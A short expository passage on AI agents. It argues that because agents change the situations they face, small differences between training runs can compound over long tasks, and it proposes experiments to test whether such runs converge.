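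Agents also differ from classifiers in that they change the situations they face, as *If Anyone Builds It* emphasizes. In the image experiments, every run was tested on the same altered photographs, but two agents that make one different choice may face different inputs from then on. If two runs have an independent 1% chance of choosing differently at each step, the chance that they are still on the same path after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Differences between runs that look negligible on single inputs could therefore matter a great deal over a long task.

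Agents trained from different seeds can act differently and still reach the same outcome, just as two competent drivers can take different roads to the same destination. Whether small differences between runs cancel out or accumulate depends on whether the agents keep correcting toward a common target, which accuracy on single photographs doesn't measure. Testing this would require training capable agents repeatedly from scratch, letting each act for a long time in an unfamiliar environment, and comparing where they end up.
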